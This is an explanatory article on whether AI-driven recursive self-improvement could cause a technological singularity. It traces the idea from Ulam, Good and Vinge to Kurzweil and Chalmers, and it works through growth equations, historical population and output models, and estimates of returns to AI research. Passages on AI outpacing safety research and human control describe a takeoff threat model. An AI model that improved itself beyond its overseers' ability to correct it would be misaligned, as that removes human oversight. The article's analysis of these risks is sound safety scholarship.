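# Will AI progress produce a technological singularity? The arguments and the evidence

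## What does "technological singularity" mean?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast for humans to foresee or control. Most people who expect one think it will come through artificial intelligence (AI). In their view, machines will become good enough at research to design better machines, which will design better ones still, until progress outruns human understanding. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity has no finite value, as with 1/x when x reaches zero. Physicists apply it to the centre of a black hole. Writers on technology borrowed the word from both fields for different purposes, and they still use it loosely. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", while also describing progress as one exponential curve with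 no decisive tipping point. Those two statements are consistent under some definitions of the singularity but not under others.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is one sentence in a memorial essay for John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing who had died the year before. In *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Later writers have relied heavily on this sentence, but it is Ulam's paraphrase, doesn't mention intelligent machines, and comes directly after von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose interest in science.

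The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He guessed, with what now looks like good foresight, that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations of Good often omit that condition, as the collection of his remarks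 at organism.earth does.

Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably", because it gives a reason to think the process could start but none to think that later improvements would be as large as earlier ones. If each generation of machines adds half as much improvement as the one before, the total stays below twice what the first generation added, however many generations there are. Most of the modern dispute is about whether the gains shrink in this way or grow.

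Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularized the term "the Singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, defines it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge expected minds more intelligent than humans to cause it, and AI was only one of his routes to them. Large computer networks might also "wake up", people might link themselves to computers so closely that they became superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain directly. He reasoned by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, but humans can run a "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would be ahead of us by a comparable margin. Vinge said he would be surprised if such minds appeared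 before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge read von Neumann as still thinking of ordinary progress. For Vinge, superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity, and without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches" that nobody properly absorbed. He called a human-like mind running very fast weakly superhuman, and a qualitatively better mind strongly superhuman. He doubted that speed alone could produce the second kind, since a dog's mind sped up to live through a thousand years of dog life might never arrive at a human insight.

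The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the word differently in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes the singularity as a future period, before the middle of this century, in which technological change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that technology continues biological evolution and that each stage supplies the tools for the next, so the powers of technology grow exponentially. He expects humans to merge with their machines, whereas in Vinge's account the machines may well leave them behind. Kurzweil says that growth rates will stay finite and that the singularity will look like a break in history only to people who have not enhanced themselves.

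### Three ideas under one name

By 2007, people were confusing the term's meanings often enough to irritate Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had used it for years. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he sorted the meanings into three schools and identified a modest claim and a strong claim for each.

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its modest claim is that technological change leads to faster change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that technological progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when particular technologies, including AI, will arrive.

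In Vinge's sense, the singularity is a limit to prediction, which Yudkowsky named the event horizon after the boundary of a black hole. The modest version of the claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. The strong version is that the future beyond them is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as smart. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. You would have to play at its level to know where it would move. This example does not fully support the strong claim, because an outcome may be predictable even when the steps to it are not. Someone who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict, quite confidently, that it will beat an amateur.

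Good and Yudkowsky himself hold the intelligence explosion view. On this view, intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a supercritical nuclear chain reaction, and the process produces minds far more intelligent than humans before it meets physical limits.

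Yudkowsky observed that the modest versions of these claims support one another, but the strong versions tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the state of technology in 2099. This contradicts the event horizon, because it predicts what superhuman minds will do. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because those minds should make progress faster than the old trend. So evidence for one idea isn't necessarily evidence for another. Decades of steady exponential improvement in chips are good evidence for accelerating change, but little evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

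### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The difference between fast growth and a singularity in the strict sense is easy to see in two equations. Let x be some measure of technology, t time, and k a positive constant. If x grows in proportion to its own size, then

dx/dt = kx, with the solution x = x₀·e^(kt),

where x₀ is the starting value. This is exponential growth. The doubling time is about 0.69/k and never changes. The value becomes enormous if you wait, but at every date, however distant, it is finite. Nor does the curve have any special point at which it turns explosive. Kurzweil writes of the "knee of the curve", but an exponential multiplies by the same factor in every equal interval, and where the knee seems to sit depends on how someone has scaled the chart.

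Now let the rate of growth rise with x as well, so that doubling x quadruples the speed at which it grows:

dx/dt = kx².

Dividing by x² and integrating from the start gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = kt, and therefore

x = x₀/(1 − k·x₀·t).

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(k·x₀), and x grows without bound as t approaches that date. This is called hyperbolic growth. The first doubling takes 1/(2k·x₀), and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1.

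The table compares the two with x₀ = 1 and k = 0.1, so both quantities initially grow at 10% a year.

| Years elapsed | Exponential (dx/dt = kx) | Hyperbolic (dx/dt = kx²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.99 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no finite value |
| 50 | 148 | – |

For the first five years, an observer with noisy data could hardly tell the columns apart. Most of the difference between them appears in the last few months.

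Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that growth has a vertical asymptote if dx/dt equals x raised to any power above one, but not if dx/dt = x·log(x), starting from x above one. The latter equation produces a double exponential, which eventually outgrows every ordinary exponential but remains finite at all times. So even conclusive evidence of shrinking doubling times would not by itself establish that a singularity in the mathematical sense lies ahead. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that people now apply "Singularity" to almost any rapid AI take-off, whether or not the growth is hyperbolic.

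Nothing physical becomes infinite, and Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field thinks otherwise. The models leave out whatever eventually slows the process. For exponential growth the textbook repair is to subtract a small braking term:

dx/dt = kx − kx²/K.

While x is far below the ceiling K, the extra term is negligible and growth looks exponential. As x nears K, growth slows toward zero, so the whole path is an S-curve. A hyperbolic process can have a ceiling too. Forecasters can learn almost nothing from early data about where the ceiling is, because the extra term has no visible effect until x is already a fair fraction of K.

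The question then becomes how far and how fast the curve rises before it levels off, since it won't reach infinity. If the hyperbolic process in the table has a ceiling near 2, it levels off after about five years and looks like ordinary progress. If the ceiling is far above 1,000, the process rises a hundredfold between year 9 and year 10, and the equation's later failure will matter little to people living through that year. A hyperbola might fit only a short stretch of time, as Ord remarks, and still fit a very large range of capabilities.

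### What grows, when the subject is AI

To apply this to AI, we have to say what x measures. One ingredient is compute, the amount of calculation available for training, running and experimenting with AI models. Another is software efficiency, the amount of AI capability a fixed amount of compute yields, which rises as researchers find better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year. They combine that with the yearly growth in compute per dollar (about 1.5-fold) and in spending on hardware (about 2.5-fold) to estimate that "effective compute" grows roughly tenfold a year, with wide uncertainty on most of the factors.

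Effective compute is an input. Capability, meaning what AI systems can do with that input, is much harder to measure, so writers refer to two landmarks instead. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary between authors and a date for AGI means little unless its definition is given. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, which is close to what Good meant by ultraintelligence. Genewein and colleagues define it more strictly, as a system more capable than large organisations of humans.

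Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the work that makes their successors more capable, and the successors then do that work better. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as the process it may drive, and a singularity as the supposed end state. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" very broadly, including for cases where humans still do almost all the work or where the gains soon fizzle out, while Yudkowsky reserved it for improvements that raise a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on some task. Recursive self-improvement in the broad sense is already under way, so the claim that it has begun is much less dramatic than it sounds.

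The loop can also run through different parts of the industry. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that better software alone could drive from one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and from one that needs AI to speed up chip production as well. Recent modelling has concentrated on software because it has the shortest delays. Ord notes that many of these models track efficiency, in effect how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run, and suggests "labour explosion" as a more exact name. Such an explosion is closer to Vinge's weak superhumanity than to his strong kind.

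### Three claims of rising strength

Someone who says that AI progress will produce a singularity is usually making three claims. Each requires different evidence, and a reader can accept the weaker claims without accepting the stronger ones.

The weakest claim is that AI speeds up AI research. A measured gain in speed would support it, such as comparable research projects finishing sooner with AI help than without it, or a laboratory reaching a given result in fewer months with the same staff and compute. The share of code that AI writes is weaker evidence, since writing code may never have been the slow part. If AI took over most of the programming and the time from idea to tested result hardly fell, because experiments still waited for chips or human judgement, that would count against the claim.

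A stronger claim is that the speed-up is self-reinforcing. A tool that makes researchers twice as fast, but never more than that, speeds up progress without causing an explosion. For the process to sustain itself, each generation of AI has to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next improvement. Evidence for this would be a doubling time, of capability or of software efficiency, that keeps getting shorter without a matching acceleration in spending on chips and staff. The spending condition matters because more money alone can shorten doubling times for a while. Doubling times that stayed steady while AI did a growing share of the research would be evidence against the claim. In 1993 Vinge described another negative sign, in which hardware trends level off because nobody manages to automate the increasingly complex design work behind them, leaving very powerful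 machines but no runaway progress.

The strongest claim is that the result transforms the world faster than people can respond. Ord worries that recursive self-improvement would raise AI capabilities faster than safety research, deliberation inside the companies, and society's ability to understand what is happening. Evidence for this claim would have to come from outside the laboratories, in economic output, scientific results or military power changing so fast that laws and safety tests were out of date before anyone could apply them. Evidence against it would be AI that improves very quickly on technical measures but takes decades to spread through hospitals, factories and governments. Genewein and colleagues allow that AI may turn out to be a "normal technology" in this way, with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. They also describe how upheaval could happen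 without runaway self-improvement. If the cost of today's AI work keeps falling at least fourfold a year, a job that needs a billion dollars of compute now would cost less than a thousand dollars in ten years. Large social change would therefore not be enough to show that an intelligence explosion had caused it.

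## Does the long history of technology point to a singularity?

One argument for a singularity extrapolates from history and does not require AI to improve itself. Population, output and technology have grown at a rising pace over thousands of years, and if this pattern continues, change will become too fast to follow some time this century. People who make this argument usually expect AI to sustain the acceleration, but they take their dates from the historical curve, so the argument depends on how reliable that curve is.

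### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The best-known version is Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. In a statement for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he argues that technology builds on itself. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used computers that filled in many details of the next design. He concludes that improvements multiply, where we would expect them to add. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he complains that people have always missed this because they expect a future much like their present.

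Kurzweil's main evidence is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed the trend in 1965. It describes one industry's output, which companies have spent heavily to maintain, and no law of nature guarantees it. Kurzweil traced the price of calculation back to about 1900, long before chips existed, and counts five technologies since then: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each improved quickly, and when one stalled, as vacuum tubes did when engineers could not shrink them any further, the next took over. Kurzweil can therefore accept that chips must eventually reach physical limits and still argue that a sixth technology will continue the trend.

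Even if Kurzweil is right, the result is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he says the rate of technological progress doubles every decade. Adding that up from 2000 to 2100 gives about 15,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, but this is still exponential growth, which does not become infinite at any finite date. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports Kurzweil's dates as 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human can and 2045 for the Singularity, when merging with machines will have multiplied our intelligence a billionfold. The 2045 date therefore reflects his judgement about how much progress is enough to count as the Singularity.

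It is also hard to use a trend in components to forecast how the world will change. *Accelerating Intelligence* predicted that by 2009 computers would disappear as separate objects and eyeglasses would project images directly onto our retinas. Chips kept improving up to 2009, and the essay's forecast of fast wireless internet everywhere was much closer to right, but most people were still looking at screens, as they are now.

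### The population curve that ended on 13 November 2026

A stricter form of the argument uses a curve that really does reach infinity. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted them to

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k,

where N is the number of people, t the year, K about 179 billion and k about 0.99. The date t₀, at which the denominator reaches zero, came out at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. That decimal falls in mid-November, and the authors chose Friday the 13th. Because k is so close to one, population doubles each time the years remaining fall by half.

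The paper justifies this shape by arguing that humans can communicate and cooperate against nature, so a larger population might grow faster per head. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles, whose numbers follow an S-curve. The formula fit the population data closely, with a typical error of about 7%. The paper calculates that Napoleon could have used it to predict doomsday to within 30 years. Run backwards, however, the formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, well before the universe existed.

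The table sets the formula's values beside rounded United Nations population figures.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| January 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For two decades after publication, population ran ahead of the curve. But its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). To stay on the curve, the growth rate would have had to keep rising, to 3.7% a year by 2000. Population itself took longer to fall behind because it had been above the curve. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) says it fell below the curve around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds it still ahead in 1994.

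The cause was a fall in births. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, explains that better medicine, sanitation and food had driven the population boom by keeping more children alive. Families then chose to have fewer, helped by contraception and the move to cities. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The rate is now slightly below half, though nobody built such a mechanism for the whole world.

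The predicted date has now passed. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) relays a historian's remark that the formula did better than most demographers in the 1970s and 1980s. The formula fit two thousand years of data and kept working for decades after publication, but it did not predict the change that ended the trend. That should worry anyone who relies on a good fit.

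### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his co-authors explained only loosely why a large population should grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer gave a better explanation in 1993, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee. It relies on the fact that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for anyone else. If each person has some small chance of making a useful discovery, twice as many people will make twice as many discoveries, and all of them can use the results.

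A simplified version takes two steps. Let A be the level of technology and P the population, and suppose that technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people:

(dA/dt)/A = cP.

Suppose also that people live near subsistence, as most did before 1800. Better farming then produces more people, with little change in how well they live, so that P rises in proportion to A. The two must therefore grow at the same rate, which gives

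dP/dt = cP².

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth from the previous section. People have ideas, ideas raise output, and output feeds more people.

Kremer tested a more general version, in which the growth rate rises with P raised to a power B. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and any positive B produces infinity at a finite date. Using population estimates from a million years ago to 1960, he put B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, according to David Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). So growth had risen with population. But the data end just before the worldwide fall in births, so the estimate describes a period when the feedback still worked.

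### One curve or several steps

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that history was one smooth acceleration. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled the total output of the world since two million BC as a series of eras, each with its own steady growth rate. In his preferred fit, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years under industry once that mode is fully established. His average error was 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. (The comparison flatters his model somewhat, since it has more adjustable numbers.)

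The world economy grew more than a hundred times faster in each new era than in the last, and Hanson asked what would follow if that happened again. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is 144 times shorter than farming's, and another speedup of that size would cut it to 16 days. A speedup as large as the one from hunting to farming would cut it to about nine days. So the next era, if there is one, might double the world economy every week or two. Hanson thought it could arrive within a century and mentioned computers that replace human labour as a possible cause.

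That is a lot to rest on two transitions, or three if you count the earlier growth of animal brains, as Hanson does. His other fit, a plain sum of exponentials, gives possible doubling times for the next era from a few weeks to four years. The 6.3-year doubling time is also doubtful. When Hanson wrote, world output was doubling about every 15 years, and he attributed the gap to a slow transition still under way, with the new mode taking over around 2020. Growth should therefore have sped up towards his number, but by Roodman's figures output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

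Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats it as undisputed that the industrial era is much shorter and much faster than what came before, but leaves open whether continuous acceleration or a new growth mode explains it. This matters for forecasting because continuous acceleration implies that growth should be rising now. If growth instead moves through separate modes, a century of steady growth is what we would expect between jumps, and it gives us very little evidence about whether or when another jump will come.

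Roodman, then a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, returned to the single curve but added chance. His data on gross world product, the combined output of all economies, run from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, and random shocks occur at every instant, so a plague or an early invention can change all later growth. In simulations that start in 10,000 BC, output sometimes explodes by 3000 BC and sometimes has not exploded by AD 5000.

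Roodman estimated B at 0.55, which means each doubling of output takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. In the model, the chance that output never reaches infinity is about one in 10⁶⁹.

That last number allows for random shocks and for error in the fitted values, but it assumes that the equation itself is right, so it shouldn't be read as a real-world probability, and Roodman doesn't read it as one. His own checks suggest that the equation is not quite right. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90% of the paths the model generated from earlier data, so the industrial revolution looks like more than ordinary noise. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. A simpler curve that he fitted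 to the same data reaches 500 trillion dollars in 2037. That would require growth of about 11% a year from the 2019 level, compared with an average of under 4% from 2000 to 2019.

Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the equation will eventually fail, because real innovations take time to spread and real economies use up resources. When he added a depletable natural resource to a related model, output shot up and then collapsed. He concludes that an economy that grows faster as it gets larger is unstable and could expand or shrink sharply. If the old pattern continues, he thinks AI is the most likely route to another explosion.

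### Hindsight, S-curves and thin data

Kurzweil also supports his law with a list of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, separated by ever shorter gaps. Hindsight could produce this pattern. Suppose people remember one great event from 1,000 years ago, another from 500 years ago, and others from 250 and 125 years ago, because recent events seem more important to them. The gaps halve each time, so the series appears to converge on the present. Someone in 1500 who remembered events in the same way would have found a series converging on 1500. The writer Kevin Kelly has made much the same criticism of Kurzweil's chart.

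Kurzweil responded to the charge that he had chosen his milestones selectively by pooling more than a dozen lists from different sources. That averages out one author's tastes, but nearly all the list-makers were looking back from roughly the same date. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had assembled such lists himself, fitted them with both an exponential and an S-curve and preferred the S-curve. He concluded that the rate of change had already peaked and would decline. His forecast relies on the same doubtful milestones as Kurzweil's and deserves little more confidence, but milestones that can support opposite predictions can't settle whether change will keep accelerating.

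Population counts largely avoid this problem, since nobody chooses which people to include. But they could still be tracing the early part of an S-curve, which looks exponential. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, and his argument relies on a new one starting whenever an old one flattens. That has happened several times in computing, which makes computing a favorable example for him. It hasn't happened in aviation, at least for speed. Roodman points out that the Moon landing and the Boeing 747 are half a century old, and that flight progressed far more in the half-century before them than it has since.

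The ancient figures are also much less reliable than the smooth charts suggest. The widely used Atlas of World Population History says it hasn't pulled numbers out of the sky, then jokingly adds, "Well, not often." There is hardly any independent evidence for ancient output. Roodman's starting value is four million people multiplied by 400 dollars a year, a standard guess at subsistence income. Output estimates for the years before 1800 are therefore mostly population estimates converted into dollars. The studies by Kremer, Hanson and Roodman also share much of their early data, so they can't count as three separate confirmations.

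### The feedback that broke

The slowdown since the 1960s weakens the argument more than any of this, but it has an explanation that leaves part of the argument intact. In Kremer's loop, extra output leads to more people, but that step fails once families respond to wealth by having fewer children. Output can then keep rising without a matching rise in the number of people who have ideas. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this change can explain both the acceleration of the past 10,000 years and the steady growth in income per person in the leading economies over the past 150.

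AI might restore the missing step. If software can do research, a richer economy can buy more chips and run more artificial researchers without waiting for a new generation to grow up. Scott Alexander popularized this argument in an essay that SSC Podcast (2019) carried with a warning that it was very speculative. Davidson's report, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), finds that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth, meaning more than 30% a year, once machines can substitute very effectively for human labour.

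Roodman illustrates how fast such a loop can run with an economy that has one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Reinvestment then doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvesting at the same rate adds four units to each input, taking it from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. One more round takes each input to 42 and output to 1,764. If technology or labour grows at a fixed rate instead, the explosion may never come.

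The demographic explanation is plausible but incomplete. Roodman notes that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person grew steadily at about 1.7% a year throughout. If population growth alone set the pace of ideas, American growth should have slowed long ago. Perhaps ideas from the rest of the world made up the difference, or a rising share of people going into research did. But economists have no simple theory of why growth stayed so steady, so it is hard to be sure what would happen if the number of researchers began to rise with output again, especially as new ideas may be getting harder to find.

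Roodman's model produced the year 2047 by assuming that the feedback from output to growth never stopped, so that date does not apply to this version of the argument, in which AI restarts the feedback. The restart would come whenever artificial researchers become good enough and cheap enough to replace human ones, and twelve thousand years of population and output figures contain no information about when that will be.

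## How could AI that improves AI produce runaway progress?

Once AI can do AI research, better AI produces more research, which leads to still better AI. This loop might not run away, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Philosophers first argued about this without numbers, but researchers now use a short equation from growth economics that shows where the argument for runaway progress can fail.

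### Chalmers's argument and its weakest premise

Good explained how machines could begin to improve on their own designs, but not why the later gains should be as large as the first. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out as premises, so that readers could see which one they doubted:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an ordinary human.
2. If there is such AI, there will be AI more intelligent than any human, which he calls AI+.
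3. If there is AI+, there will be AI far more intelligent than any human, which he calls AI++.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Each line of Chalmers's argument applies only "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents it. He allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later step, so he could be right even if no single year ever brought dramatic change.

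The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and complained, in a piece carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that Chalmers refused to say what AI, AI+ and AI++ meant. The published paper does define them. AI++, for instance, is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. But the definitions rank levels of intelligence without giving a unit of measurement, and the argument soon depends on comparing the sizes of different gains.

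Chalmers supports premise 1 partly by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should eventually be able to do the same. For premise 2, he argues that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend, for example by using faster computers or better learning algorithms. Today's AI fits this description, since developers routinely improve it by training with more compute.

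The argument depends mostly on premise 3. In a commentary on the paper, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2012) restates the case for this premise as an induction that if intelligence of degree n exists, we can expect degree n+1 eventually, and this seems true for any n. The numbering makes every step look the same size, but if the steps shrink, the series can continue forever without getting close to AI++.

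Chalmers's argument for runaway progress depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose humans build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the machine is also a 10% better designer, it can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. If each generation repeats the gain, the 50th is about 117 times as intelligent as humans, though it is unclear whether such a number means anything. But if a gain in intelligence improves design ability by only half as much, the second machine improves on the first by 5%, the third on the second by 2.5%, and the series levels off about 21% above human intelligence.

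Chalmers thought that denying the proportionality thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. In his 2012 reply to commentators, he expressed "a mild disappointment" that none of them had concentrated on it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), Thorstad attacked roughly this part of the argument, claiming that the argument rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth and that Chalmers's defence does not rescue it.

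Even if the proportionality thesis is true, it doesn't specify how long each generation of AI would take. Chalmers discusses timing separately and calls rapid acceleration a "speed explosion". Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that human-level AI running on those computers then takes over the engineering. After one doubling, the AI engineers think twice as fast and need only one year for the next. After that they need six months, then three, and since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, the formula gives infinite speed after four years. This assumes that later doublings take no more thought than the first, an assumption that the equation researchers now use does not make.

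### The equation for the loop

The equation replaces intelligence, which has no agreed scale, with software efficiency:

dS/dt = k·S^(1−β)·L^λ.

S is software efficiency (capability per unit of compute), and dS/dt is how fast it is rising. L is research labour, the amount of thinking that goes into improving AI, whether people or machines do it. The constant k sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate, which makes the two Greek letters easier to interpret:

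growth rate of S = k·L^λ / S^β.

Lambda (λ) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another, a problem economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%.

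Beta (β) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, they never get harder, as in the speed explosion. If β is 0.5, the same researchers improve efficiency about 29% more slowly after each doubling.

While humans do the research, L changes only as companies hire. If they stopped hiring, growth in S would slow down, because S^β in the denominator keeps rising. To hold the growth rate constant, they would have to raise L by enough to cancel the added difficulty, which takes β/λ doublings of research labour for every doubling of efficiency. The reciprocal of that number is the returns to research:

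r = λ/β.

If r is 2, for example, each doubling of the total research effort produces two doublings of efficiency. Researchers can measure r while humans are still doing the work, which is why much of the debate is about estimates of r from past data.

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L is no longer a matter of hiring. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L doubles whenever S does. In the equation, we can replace L with S and absorb any constant into k:

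growth rate of S = k·S^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1, so the growth rate increases as S rises and S grows hyperbolically. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. If r is below 1, each doubling of S takes longer than the last. Doubling efficiency doubles research labour, so growth accelerates only if the next doubling of efficiency requires less than a doubling of research labour.

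In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher. It writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If each new doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the second takes six papers and three months, the third takes 18 papers and four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up if the number of papers required less than doubles each time, because the number of researchers doubles.

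This calculation is simplified in two ways. First, it treats AI progress as a growing number of equally able researchers, but better software may also make each researcher smarter. Forethought counts an improvement in ability as a doubling if it raises the total output of thought as much as doubling the number of copies would. That is sensible but hard to measure, because nobody knows how many average researchers it takes to match a brilliant one. Second, most data on software progress concern the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to operate a trained model. Both requirements have fallen at similar rates in image recognition, but they could fall at different rates elsewhere.

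### Why "above 1" does not mean "fast"

Suppose AI takes over all the research, and the first doubling of software efficiency after that takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In the table, β is fixed at 0.5 and λ varies.

| λ | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | Formula diverges after |
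|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.07 times | 22 months | 13.9 years | never |
| 0.5 | 1 | the same | 12 months | 10 years | never |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.93 times | 6.4 months | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 times | 16 days | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency about a thousandfold. With r at 1.2, this takes seven and a half years, only a quarter less than it would under steady exponential growth. The formula reaches infinity after 15 years, which leaves plenty of time for something the equation omits to slow progress. With r at 2, the same gain takes a little over three years, and most of the acceleration comes in the last few months.

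It would also be hard to tell early on whether r was above or below the threshold. The first three doublings take about 34 months when r is 1.2 and 39 months when r is 0.8. Ordinary errors in measuring software progress could easily hide that five-month difference, even though only the faster loop would count as an explosion.

An r above 1 means that growth will speed up, but r alone doesn't determine how soon the change becomes noticeable. The change from one doubling to the next depends on the difference between λ and β, while r is their ratio. If λ is 1 and β is 0.83, r is again 1.2, but the formula diverges after about nine years. Research gets harder more quickly in this case, but extra researchers help much more.

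All the times in the table also scale with the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes one month, an r of 1.2 leads to divergence after 15 months.

### The jump when AI takes over the research

The first doubling could well be short, because L may rise abruptly when AI becomes able to do the whole job. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained the model can then run many copies. Forethought estimates that the compute needed to train a leading system in early 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years. Only a small group of people work on the most advanced AI, so even a fraction of those copies would greatly increase the amount of research.

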